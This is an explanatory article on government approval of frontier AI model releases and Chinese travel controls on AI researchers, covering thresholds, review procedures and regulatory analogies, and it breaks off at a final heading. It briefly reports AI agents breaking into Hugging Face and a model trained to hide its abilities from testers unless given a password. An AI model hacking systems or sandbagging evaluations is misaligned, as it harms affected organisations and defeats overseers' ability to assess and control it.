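# Government approval of new AI model releases and controls on the movement of AI researchers

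## What release approval and researcher mobility controls are

Release approval is a requirement that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model obtain a public authority's consent before selling the model or otherwise making it available to others. Mobility controls are state restrictions on where the people who build such models may travel, live or work, and on which nationals may work with the technology. For example, a state may require an engineer to get permission before travelling.

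Both kinds of control have long histories outside AI. Drug makers need permission to sell a new medicine, and the Chinese government has for years restricted the travel of nuclear scientists and of executives at state firms, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026. That year, US officials began reviewing leading companies' new AI models before release, though no statute required it, and China began requiring leading AI staff at private firms to get permission before going abroad. The two developments had separate origins and mostly different aims, and a government can adopt either measure without the other.

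### Models, weights and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, defines the term by danger as well as capability. Under its definition, a frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition says "could" because a rule that applied only to models already known to be dangerous would come too late to require the tests that reveal the danger. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow systems, such as one that only designs toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted laws could deal with those. A model that a particular rule applies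 to because it meets the rule's threshold is usually called a covered model.

A model's weights are the numbers that scale the signals passing through its neural network and so determine how an input becomes an output, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Training finds good weights. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced models of 2023 at tens of millions of dollars, while running a finished model cost vastly less. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

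Releasing a model means making it available outside its developer. A developer can offer the model as an online service, where users send requests and the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can then watch for misuse, refuse customers or switch the service off. A developer can instead make the model open-weight by publishing the weights for anyone to download, but nobody can recall the copies afterward.

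Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released, and it can be extensive. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model publicly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, says the company first held a 24-hour review, which it had never done before, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the internal systems it worked with. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that internal use blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. A company might never sell a model and use it only to create other products to sell.

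### Degrees of control

Between complete freedom and prohibition lie several degrees of control.

| Applies to | Measure | What it obliges someone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Notification | The developer tells an authority about a model but need not wait for an answer |
| Releases | Pre-release review | The developer lets government testers examine the model before release, whether or not they can block it |
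| Releases | Approval requirement | The developer holds the model back until an authority permits its release |
| Releases | Power to withdraw | The developer takes a released model out of service when an authority orders it |
| People | Advice | Nothing in law; officials tell researchers which trips to avoid |
| People | Duty to report travel | The researcher tells officials about a trip but needs no consent |
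| People | Exit permission | The researcher obtains official consent before each trip abroad |
| People | Exit ban | The researcher stays in the country until the authority lifts its order |
| People | Limits on foreign staff | The employer keeps some foreign nationals away from a technology, or gets a licence for them |

Pre-release review and an approval requirement can look the same from outside, because in both, officials test an unreleased model and discuss the results with the company. They differ when the two sides disagree or the officials have not finished. If the reviewers cannot block the release, the company may release the model on the day it had planned. Under an approval requirement, that would be unlawful. The deadline rule is then important because it determines whether the release may proceed or must wait when the authority has not decided in time.

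Anderljung and colleagues describe three levels of regulation. The lowest is voluntary standards and certification, and the next is a supervisory authority that can fine or publicly name companies that break the rules. The highest is licensing, under which a company must pass a check before it acts, rather than face punishment afterwards. They distinguish a licence to deploy a model, which resembles the rule for medicines, from a licence to develop one. A development licence might require a company to assess the risks before it starts a large training run and to show that it can protect the weights from theft. Development licences are rarer in other industries, but the paper gives precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who handle the riskiest pathogens must register with the government. Their main reason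 for considering a development licence was that thieves can take a model before its release, when a deployment licence does not yet apply.

The power to order a model withdrawn is strong against an online service but close to useless once the model's weights have been published. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. According to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites within a week, in breach of Meta's terms. Ordering Meta to withdraw the model would not have removed those copies.

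Most examples of travel controls come from China, and most of the reporting relies on unnamed sources. Officials advised AI executives in March 2025 against visiting the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some engineers at private firms have had to report their trips, others now need consent for each one, and investigators barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving. Where a researcher needs permission, officials can stop a trip by not answering, whereas a ban requires them to issue an order against a particular person. Rules in force since 15 September 2026 allow such orders against people deemed to endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

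Limits on foreign staff bind the employer, and they affect people who have come into a country rather than citizens who want to leave it. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export", so a company may need an export licence to share it with a foreign employee in the same office. A single order can restrict both a model and a company's staff. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that when the US Commerce Secretary told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

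### Why a state would control both

AI capability spreads between developers and countries by several routes, of which release is the easiest. Anyone who downloads published weights has the whole model. If a model is offered only as an online service, others can still train imitations on its outputs. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used sample answers from an OpenAI model to train a version of LLaMA for less than $600, although later research found that this method did not match the larger model's capabilities. Weights can also be stolen, even if the model has never been released.

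Chips and people matter to a rival that wants to build its own model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2025 that the best models depend on computing infrastructure, algorithms and data, and that a developer lacking any of these cannot succeed (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). Researchers take algorithms with them when they move, including ones their employer has never published. They also take tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, such as a feel for why a training run is going wrong. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on a newly announced result within one or two years, helped by simple methods and freely available data. Google DeepMind developed a language model that outperformed GPT-3 on many tests about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

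Closing one of these routes leaves the others open. Leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba need permission to travel, yet Alibaba gives away the weights of its Qwen models, which RUSI describes as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This combination makes sense if the Chinese authorities mainly want to keep the ability to make the next model, because a model's weights do not fully reveal how its developers trained it.

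Whether a control works depends on its aim, and governments have at least three: preventing harm from a model, keeping technology from a rival, and keeping talent at home. A check before release suits the first aim, because the danger comes from what users of any nationality can do with the model. Restricting its developers' travel does little to prevent that harm. To keep technology from a rival, an authority has to examine more than safety, because a model that is harmless in use can still embody methods worth copying. But cutting off foreigners' access to a dangerous model does not stop criminals at home from using it.

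Secrecy and retention of talent are different goals, though requiring permission to leave appears to serve both. The concerns behind the Chinese advice of March 2025 included data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. But a rule that stops leaks can also cause a country to lose researchers. The Straits Times reports that the permission requirement may make it harder for Chinese firms to recruit and keep people, and may force ambitious engineers to decide earlier in their careers whether to stay or go abroad. Engineers who leave before they are important enough for the official list take less knowledge with them, which helps secrecy, but the country still loses them.

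### From the licensing proposals of 2023 to Mythos Preview

The most prominent discussion of licensing frontier models took place before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman asked for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment, for example on whether it can copy itself onto outside computers. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted an agency more like the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator. A developer would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and qualified outsiders would judge it. Marcus also wanted the agency to be able to recall products already on the market.

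Christina Montgomery of IBM was more doubtful. She preferred to regulate uses of AI through existing agencies, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and would accept licences only for some tools, and only "potentially". Senator Mazie Hirono thought regulating by use would be difficult because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, but she could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology either. Altman replied that he wanted licences for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for what models could do in 2023. That July, Anderljung and colleagues similarly thought licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities and where other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that rules made too early could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, that regulators might lack expertise, and that regulation can strengthen established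 companies. In September, the two senators who led the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a legislative framework that included licensing by an independent body. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) summarises the framework, which Congress did not enact.

By 2025 the politics had turned against prior approval. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office. When Altman returned to the Senate that May, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, and Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed, and the Democratic senator Brian Schatz said he knew of nobody on his side proposing European-style preapproval. Cruz had asked a leading question, and Altman did say that some policy was good,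 but he did not repeat the distinction he had drawn two years earlier between existing models and much more powerful ones.

A decision by Anthropic revived the idea. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of its hacking ability. The model could find unknown software flaws and work out how to exploit them, in most cases without human guidance. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June it began adding about 150 more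 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

No law required this restraint, and according to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the company's own safety policy either. The restraint therefore depended on one company's judgement, and its effect was short-lived. By 5 May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's capabilities, and on 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use. RUSI notes that some observers took the episode for a publicity stunt, but the White House took it seriously and within a month of the announcement was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. The executive order that followed in June, however, made the arrangement voluntary.

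Companies have cooperated with these government reviews. In July, Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with US officials before the wide release of GPT-5.6, but he did not detail them (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). In September, he confirmed to Axios that the government had also reviewed the company's newer model, Astra (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He said the process was voluntary, but added, "we of course did it."

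## Which models and which changes would need approval

While reviews are voluntary, companies and officials can decide case by case which models to examine. A law that bans unapproved releases has to define in advance which models it covers, so that developers can tell whether a release would be illegal. Legislators and officials have mostly set such thresholds by the amount of computing used in training, the cost of that computing, the developer's revenue, and the model's test results. An approval law also has to define when a changed model counts as a new one, which can matter as much as the threshold because developers update their products often.

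### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate it by multiplying six by the number of weights in use and by the number of word fragments in the training data. They can also calculate it from the number of chips, their running time and the speed they achieved. The developer therefore knows the planned figure before training and the actual figure afterwards. Outsiders have to guess because companies usually keep the inputs secret.

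*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) gives the two best-known thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses 10^26, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). All three thresholds trigger duties other than obtaining approval, but an approval requirement could use the same numbers.

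The governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) observes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that compute appeals to regulators because it is measurable, knowable before training and tied to expensive hardware. But a compute threshold can cover a mediocre model whose training was wasteful, and miss a capable one if its developer trains efficiently or plans the run to finish just below the threshold.

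There is strong evidence from a leading developer that compute is becoming less useful as a measure. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and software rewards success, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Kaplan also thought that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26 operations, even if it didn't limit the pace of its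 own research. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it, according to 机器之心's Chinese account of the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out, however, that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. A threshold at that level might then still cover the models that worried the White House in the spring, though perhaps not their successors. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5, released in June, could have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, and that training methods introduced since then need about a third of the compute for the same result. If he is right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, and further gains in efficiency would bring it below the threshold.

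One response is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on remarks by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. McCandlish also said that the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into that platform in July, fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the hack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. But a lower compute threshold might not have changed that, because SB 53 treats a developer's loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it results in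 death or bodily injury.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring pretraining loss instead, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, but it misses whatever the model learns later. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of combined test results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that loss is also hard to compare between companies, because they use different data and split text into fragments differently. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's worry that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside,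 since customers do not pay for low loss.

### Training cost and revenue

A threshold can also be based on the cost of training compute. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US House bill from July 2026 on emergency shutdowns, applies only if training a system costs more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The developer can estimate this cost before training and calculate it afterwards. Using market prices stops a company that owns its chips from reporting a lower figure than one that rents them. But a fall in chip rental prices can bring an equally dangerous model under the threshold, and a rise can push a harmless one over it. Like a compute threshold, a cost threshold also misses dangerous models that are trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

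Revenue is the easiest quantity to check because it appears in audited accounts, but the final figure is not available until the year ends. Legislators use it mainly to spare small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold and had revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, above $500 million in the preceding year. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would set a lower revenue threshold of $50 million but apply it to every "frontier developer", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A test based on revenue alone would cover a large company with a harmless model but miss a well-funded start-up with a dangerous model and no customers.

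The Kill Switch bill sets a threshold of $500 million in revenue in the prior year, counting only revenue from the system itself. This may suit a power to shut down systems already in wide use, but it could not work as a trigger for approval, because a model has earned nothing before its release. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill applies only to systems offered to others, and that breach involved a model OpenAI had not released.

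### Tested capability

A capability threshold is based on the abilities that worry the authority. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in success between the two groups shows how much the model helps. Officials or outside testers can run such a test if the developer gives them access, and a model that helps enough will cross the threshold even if it is small and cheap.

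The main weakness is that a finished model can be tested only after it has been trained. By the time the results arrive, the developer has paid for the training, thieves may have had a chance to take the weights, and the model may already be in use by the company's staff, as it was with Mythos Preview. Developers can test partly trained versions, and researchers can forecast test scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) evaluated six forecasting methods, some of which predict scores directly from compute or release date and others through an intermediate measure of general ability. An authority can use such forecasts to anticipate models near its approval threshold, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether a company may release a particular model.

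Scores also depend on the tester's effort. According to Apollo Research's summary, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, the same study made separate forecasts for models in a basic set-up and for models with better software, tools and prompts. It did this for tests including Cybench, which measures hacking skill. If officials test a model only in the basic set-up, they may pass one that becomes dangerous once users equip it better. A test can also flag too many models if it rewards solving puzzles that have little to do with real attacks.

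The United States chose a threshold based on capability. The executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. Because the benchmark tests only hacking, the definition would exclude a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen.

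If the questions in such a test were published, developers could train a model on them or tune it to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn something from them. But keeping them secret prevents developers from working out whether their own models meet the threshold. A law-firm summary on Mondaq advises companies to assess early whether their models are likely to meet it, but without the benchmark they can only guess or ask, which the order lets them do for models still under development. This uncertainty is tolerable in a voluntary scheme. If release without approval were unlawful, a company could break the law without being able to know it, and cautious developers would submit everything.

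De Mooy proposes that the government publish a threshold for review, based on compute or categories of capability, and keep the test questions secret. Developers could then predict, before a training run ends, whether their model will face review. Export controls have worked this way for decades. Officials published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that brought a product under the rules, and classified their own methods of assessment.

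After Kaplan's disclosure, a threshold of 10^26 operations looks too high for selecting which models to test, since many capable models would fall below it and go untested. A threshold of 10^25 would miss fewer capable models but include more harmless ones, which is acceptable if testing clears them quickly. Toh and Jain similarly treat compute as a coarse first indicator and would use tests for dangerous capabilities to decide the important cases. The lower threshold would require more testing, and a determined developer could still stay below any published number.

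### What counts as a new release

The clearest case for requiring approval is a new base model trained from scratch, but a model's name doesn't reliably indicate whether its base is new. Nesov suspected that Claude Fable 5.2 was Fable 5 with more training, while other models with similarly modest version numbers may have new base models. Further training can also matter a great deal. The Sonnet models' scores rose by ten points with almost no change in pretraining loss.

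A developer can change what an AI system does without changing the model's weights. Connecting an old model to a web browser, or wrapping it in agent software that lets it plan and carry out long tasks, can make it more capable without further training. The developer can also switch off a filter that blocked requests for help with hacking. Results from tests run without the filter would still hold, but if officials approved the model because the filter worked, the system in use is no longer the one they approved.

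A developer can also change who has access to a model. Under the June order, the government asks for access up to 30 days before a developer gives a model to "trusted partners", so the process begins before a limited release. An approval law would have to state whether approval to release a model to a hundred vetted organisations also covers releasing it to the public. Publishing the weights is the most drastic change of this kind, because other people can then remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing.

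Laws usually cover changes to a model with a phrase like "substantial modification". SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. The federal draft has a similar duty and would let the Secretary of Commerce set criteria for "substantial", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A broad reading of the term adds paperwork under a reporting duty, but under an approval requirement it would delay updates, even those that repair a faulty safeguard.

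The authority's workload would depend largely on which changes need approval. Suppose a developer sells four models and updates each one monthly. If every update needs approval, the authority would receive 48 applications a year from this company. If each review takes 30 days, about four would be under way at any moment, and each model would be under review almost continuously. If only new base models need approval, there might be one or two applications a year. The law could instead cover changes above a certain size, but a developer could then make a large change in small steps, so the law should define the size of a change by its difference from the last approved version, not from the previous month's.

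### An invented model under each threshold

An imaginary model, Osprey, has 200 billion weights and is trained on 50 trillion word fragments. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives an estimate of 6 × 10^25 training operations. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, training takes about 42 million chip-hours and costs $83 million at $2 an hour. The developer's revenue in the previous year was $700 million, none of it from Osprey. Osprey scores 62 on a cyber test, and the authority's threshold is 70.

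Within a year the developer makes three changes. It adds agent software, which raises the score to 74. It then uses another 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, which raises the score to 85 and the total cost to $97 million. Finally, it publishes the weights. The table shows whether Osprey crosses each threshold, considered separately.

| Threshold | First release | Agent software | More training | Weights published |
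|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Over 10^26 operations | No | No | No | No |
| Training cost over $100 million | No | No | No | No |
| Developer's revenue over $500 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue from the model over $500 million | No | No | No | No |
| Cyber score of 70 or more | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cost result is sensitive to the price of a chip-hour. At $3, the original training would have cost $125 million, and Osprey would have crossed the cost threshold from the start. The cyber result depends on someone repeating the test after the agent software arrives, even though the weights haven't changed. Publishing the weights doesn't change any number in the table, so it would send Osprey back for review only under a law that names publication as a trigger.

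Suppose the law uses the 10^25 line and the authority approved Osprey at its first release. If "substantial modification" means adding at least a tenth of the original compute, only the reinforcement learning needs new approval. If it means a rise of ten points in the cyber score, the agent software needs approval too. If the definition also includes publishing the weights, all three updates need review, and at 30 days each the developer would spend about three months of the year waiting.

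## How a review works and how often it errs

Once a model meets the threshold, the developer notifies an authority and submits a file. Testers examine the model and report their findings, and the authority must then permit the release, permit it with conditions or refuse it. The developer may appeal, and monitoring continues after release. Lawmakers choose how much to demand at each step. Their most important choices are who has to prove what, and what happens if the authority misses its deadline.

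Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes in unusual detail how such a review would work in practice. It adapts the process the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve aircraft designs. A developer would need consent from a hypothetical federal agency before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and again before releasing it. No government has adopted the plan.

### Notice and the developer's file

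A law can require notice before training or only before release. Under Salvador's plan, a developer would report how much computing it planned to use while still designing the model. It would then apply for permission to train, describing the design, data, safety measures and data-centre security, and predicting the model's test scores at several points during training. If the actual scores were well above the predictions, the agency could demand tighter security or pause the run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests introducing requirements more gradually, starting with notice of large training runs, then risk assessments, and only later permission.

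Early notice gives testers months to prepare and lets the agency check security before there are any weights to steal. But it makes officials review projects that the developer may later change or drop. If notice comes only shortly before release, officials see a finished model but have little time to review it, at most 30 days under the US order of June 2026.

The file can show that the model meets a list of specific requirements, or it can make a general safety case. Aviation rules are specific. For instance, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. The FAA adds special conditions for features that the standard rules do not cover, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Salvador wanted every requirement for AI models to correspond to a reliable test, but accepted that early versions might have to rely more on general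 principles. A developer would then have to make a safety case, as builders and operators of nuclear plants already do, according to Belfield. Specific requirements are easier to check, but a model can meet all of them and still be dangerous in a way that nobody listed. A safety case can deal with such dangers, but the result depends more on the reviewers' judgement.

The burden of proof determines whether a model is released when the evidence is unclear. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a kind of approval in which a company must demonstrate safety through extensive testing and analysis before it can sell its product. Under that rule, a model stays unreleased if the tests are inconclusive, whereas it would be released if the authority had to prove danger.

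The developer has the model, the records and the engineers, and profits from the release, so there is a good case for giving it the burden of proof. If the authority had to prove danger, it would lose whenever it lacked the time or access to run a test. However, no set of experiments can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every use. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, also points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. A careful developer could fail to disprove such dangers because nobody knows how. One reasonable division would require the developer to prove a published list of claims, and the authority to produce evidence if it wants to block a model for any other reason.

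The law also has to say how much proof is enough. The FAA licenses a commercial space launch only if the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast together is at most 0.0001. Engineers can calculate such a figure for a rocket, but Salvador found no reliable way to do so for most AI risks. Some researchers have proposed a looser standard, which requires the risk to be below a level that everyone would call unacceptable and as low as is reasonably practicable.

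### Access to the model and who tests it

Testers can send a model requests, as a customer would, or they can have full access to its weights. Salvador favoured full access, so that officials could run any experiment the developer could. Limited access reveals fewer trade secrets and creates fewer opportunities for theft. But researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to imitate a weaker one unless the request contains a password. Testers who could only send requests might approve such a model without noticing. Testers also need proof that the model they examined is the one customers will use, and Salvador considered secretly swapping models one of the hardest enforcement problems.

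Under this plan, the developer would run most tests. Officials would watch some of them, repeat a sample that the developer could not predict, and add private tests of their own. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests shows why it matters that the developer cannot predict what officials will test. The company fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not in normal driving, and regulators learned of them only when an employee disobeyed his supervisors in 2015.

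The Boeing 737 MAX is a more serious example of what can go wrong when a regulator relies on the maker. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees make many of the findings that an aircraft meets the rules. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing later extended MCAS to more flight conditions, but its pilots hid this from the FAA officials who decided what training airlines needed, and the manuals did not mention MCAS. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to exempt the aircraft from a requirement about crew alerts. False readings from a single sensor set off MCAS before crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

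Salvador cites American aviation's record of two deaths between 2010 and 2024 as evidence that the FAA's process works. That count leaves out both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines operated the flights, and it predates the January 2025 collision over Washington that killed 67 people. The FAA had far more experience with aircraft than any government has with AI models, and it still missed a change that people inside Boeing knew about. An AI authority would probably have to let developers run routine tests, but it should run its own tests on whatever is new in a model and require notice of every change made after the first assessment.

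Other outsiders could do the testing. OpenAI's proposal relies partly on government-certified private assessors. Khan replies that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new industry that the developers pay. Private assessors would make more sense if the number of reviews grew. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

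### Findings, conditions and the deadline

A review involves a finding about what the tests showed and a decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and different people can be responsible for each. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the June order because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Separating the roles takes more time but makes it harder to adjust a test result to suit a decision that officials have already made.

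Publishing the findings also lets outsiders catch errors, though details of a model's hacking skill could help attackers. In June 2026, US administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests new models, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

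The authority can also attach conditions instead of refusing outright. In Salvador's plan, the certificate lists the permitted uses and makes all others unlawful. It can also require outside monitoring or an emergency shutdown procedure. A developer whose model fails one requirement may prefer to offer it to fewer customers, because retraining it would mean repeating a large share of the tests. Conditions preserve some of a model's benefits, but officials have to check that the developer follows them, which they cannot do for copies of published weights.

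OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, without the power to block them, and would let developers release without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. The deadline rule would force officials to work quickly and prevent them from stopping a model by doing nothing. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

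American drug law has used both rules. Under the 1938 act, a company could sell a new medicine unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects abroad, off the American market by repeatedly finding the company's application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. A company may still begin a trial in humans 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects.

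This combination would suit AI models too. A trial involves relatively few people, under supervision, so a mistake does less damage than it would in general sale. The law could let a developer give a model to a small number of vetted users if the authority did not respond, but require a decision before public release or publication of the weights. To prevent endless delay, the law could allow one extension and require officials to give reasons for it.

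### Appeal and monitoring

A developer that is refused approval can appeal to a court or to a panel of technical experts. A court is more independent of the authority, but a panel would understand the tests better and could probably decide sooner, which matters because a model may be out of date within a year. The release normally has to wait for the appeal, because a refusal would have little effect if the developer could release the model in the meantime. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If a developer that meets the published requirements has a right to release its model, the authority needs a stronger reason to refuse than if approval is discretionary.

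Under Salvador's plan, the authority and the developer would repeat tests after release, using the newest methods for drawing out a model's abilities. The developer would report incidents and accept inspections, and the authority could suspend or withdraw its approval. The plan does not require regular renewal, because new models replace old ones so quickly. But defining an incident may be difficult. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had not settled which attacks companies must report. A developer that has published a model's weights also cannot observe most incidents.

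### What aircraft, medicines and reactors can teach

Aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors all need government approval, but their regulators ask for different evidence at different times.

| | Aircraft | Medicines | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main permissions | Approval of the design, then of its manufacture | Permission for human trials, then for sale | Construction permit, then operating licence |
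| Main evidence | Tests of parts and prototypes, on the ground and in flight | Laboratory studies and trials on patients | Safety analysis of the plans, then of the finished plant |
| Who produces it | The manufacturer; FAA pilots repeat some flights | The manufacturer; FDA staff inspect and audit | The applicant; officials review and inspect |
| If problems appear later | The FAA can ground the aircraft | The FDA can seek a recall or withdraw approval | The regulator can order a shutdown |

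AI regulators could copy several of these features. Approval in stages suits AI models because they can be stolen before release, and nuclear licensing shows that a state can review a project both before the main investment and before use. In all three industries, companies produce most of the evidence and officials keep the right to inspect. Salvador expects AI developers to behave well because they will soon need approval for their next model. Drug companies have a similar incentive. Boeing depends less on frequent new designs, which may help explain the deception over the MAX.

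The kinds of evidence used in aviation and drug approval transfer less well to AI. Aviation rules reflect many decades of accidents, and engineers understand why a wing breaks. Drug trials can predict the rate of side effects because their patients resemble those who will later take the medicine. An AI model's worst harms may come from a few users who search for the most dangerous answer and try another method when one fails. Testing a random sample of ordinary requests would reveal little about those harms.

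Human drug trials can take as long as ten years, and the FDA then needs six to ten months to review the results, whereas Salvador estimated that no AI developer's lead lasts longer than a year. If AI reviews took as long as the FDA's, many models would therefore win approval only after newer ones had overtaken them. To avoid this, the plan calls for preparing the tests during training, which lasts several months, and checking results as they arrive.

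### When to release, and how often tests mislead

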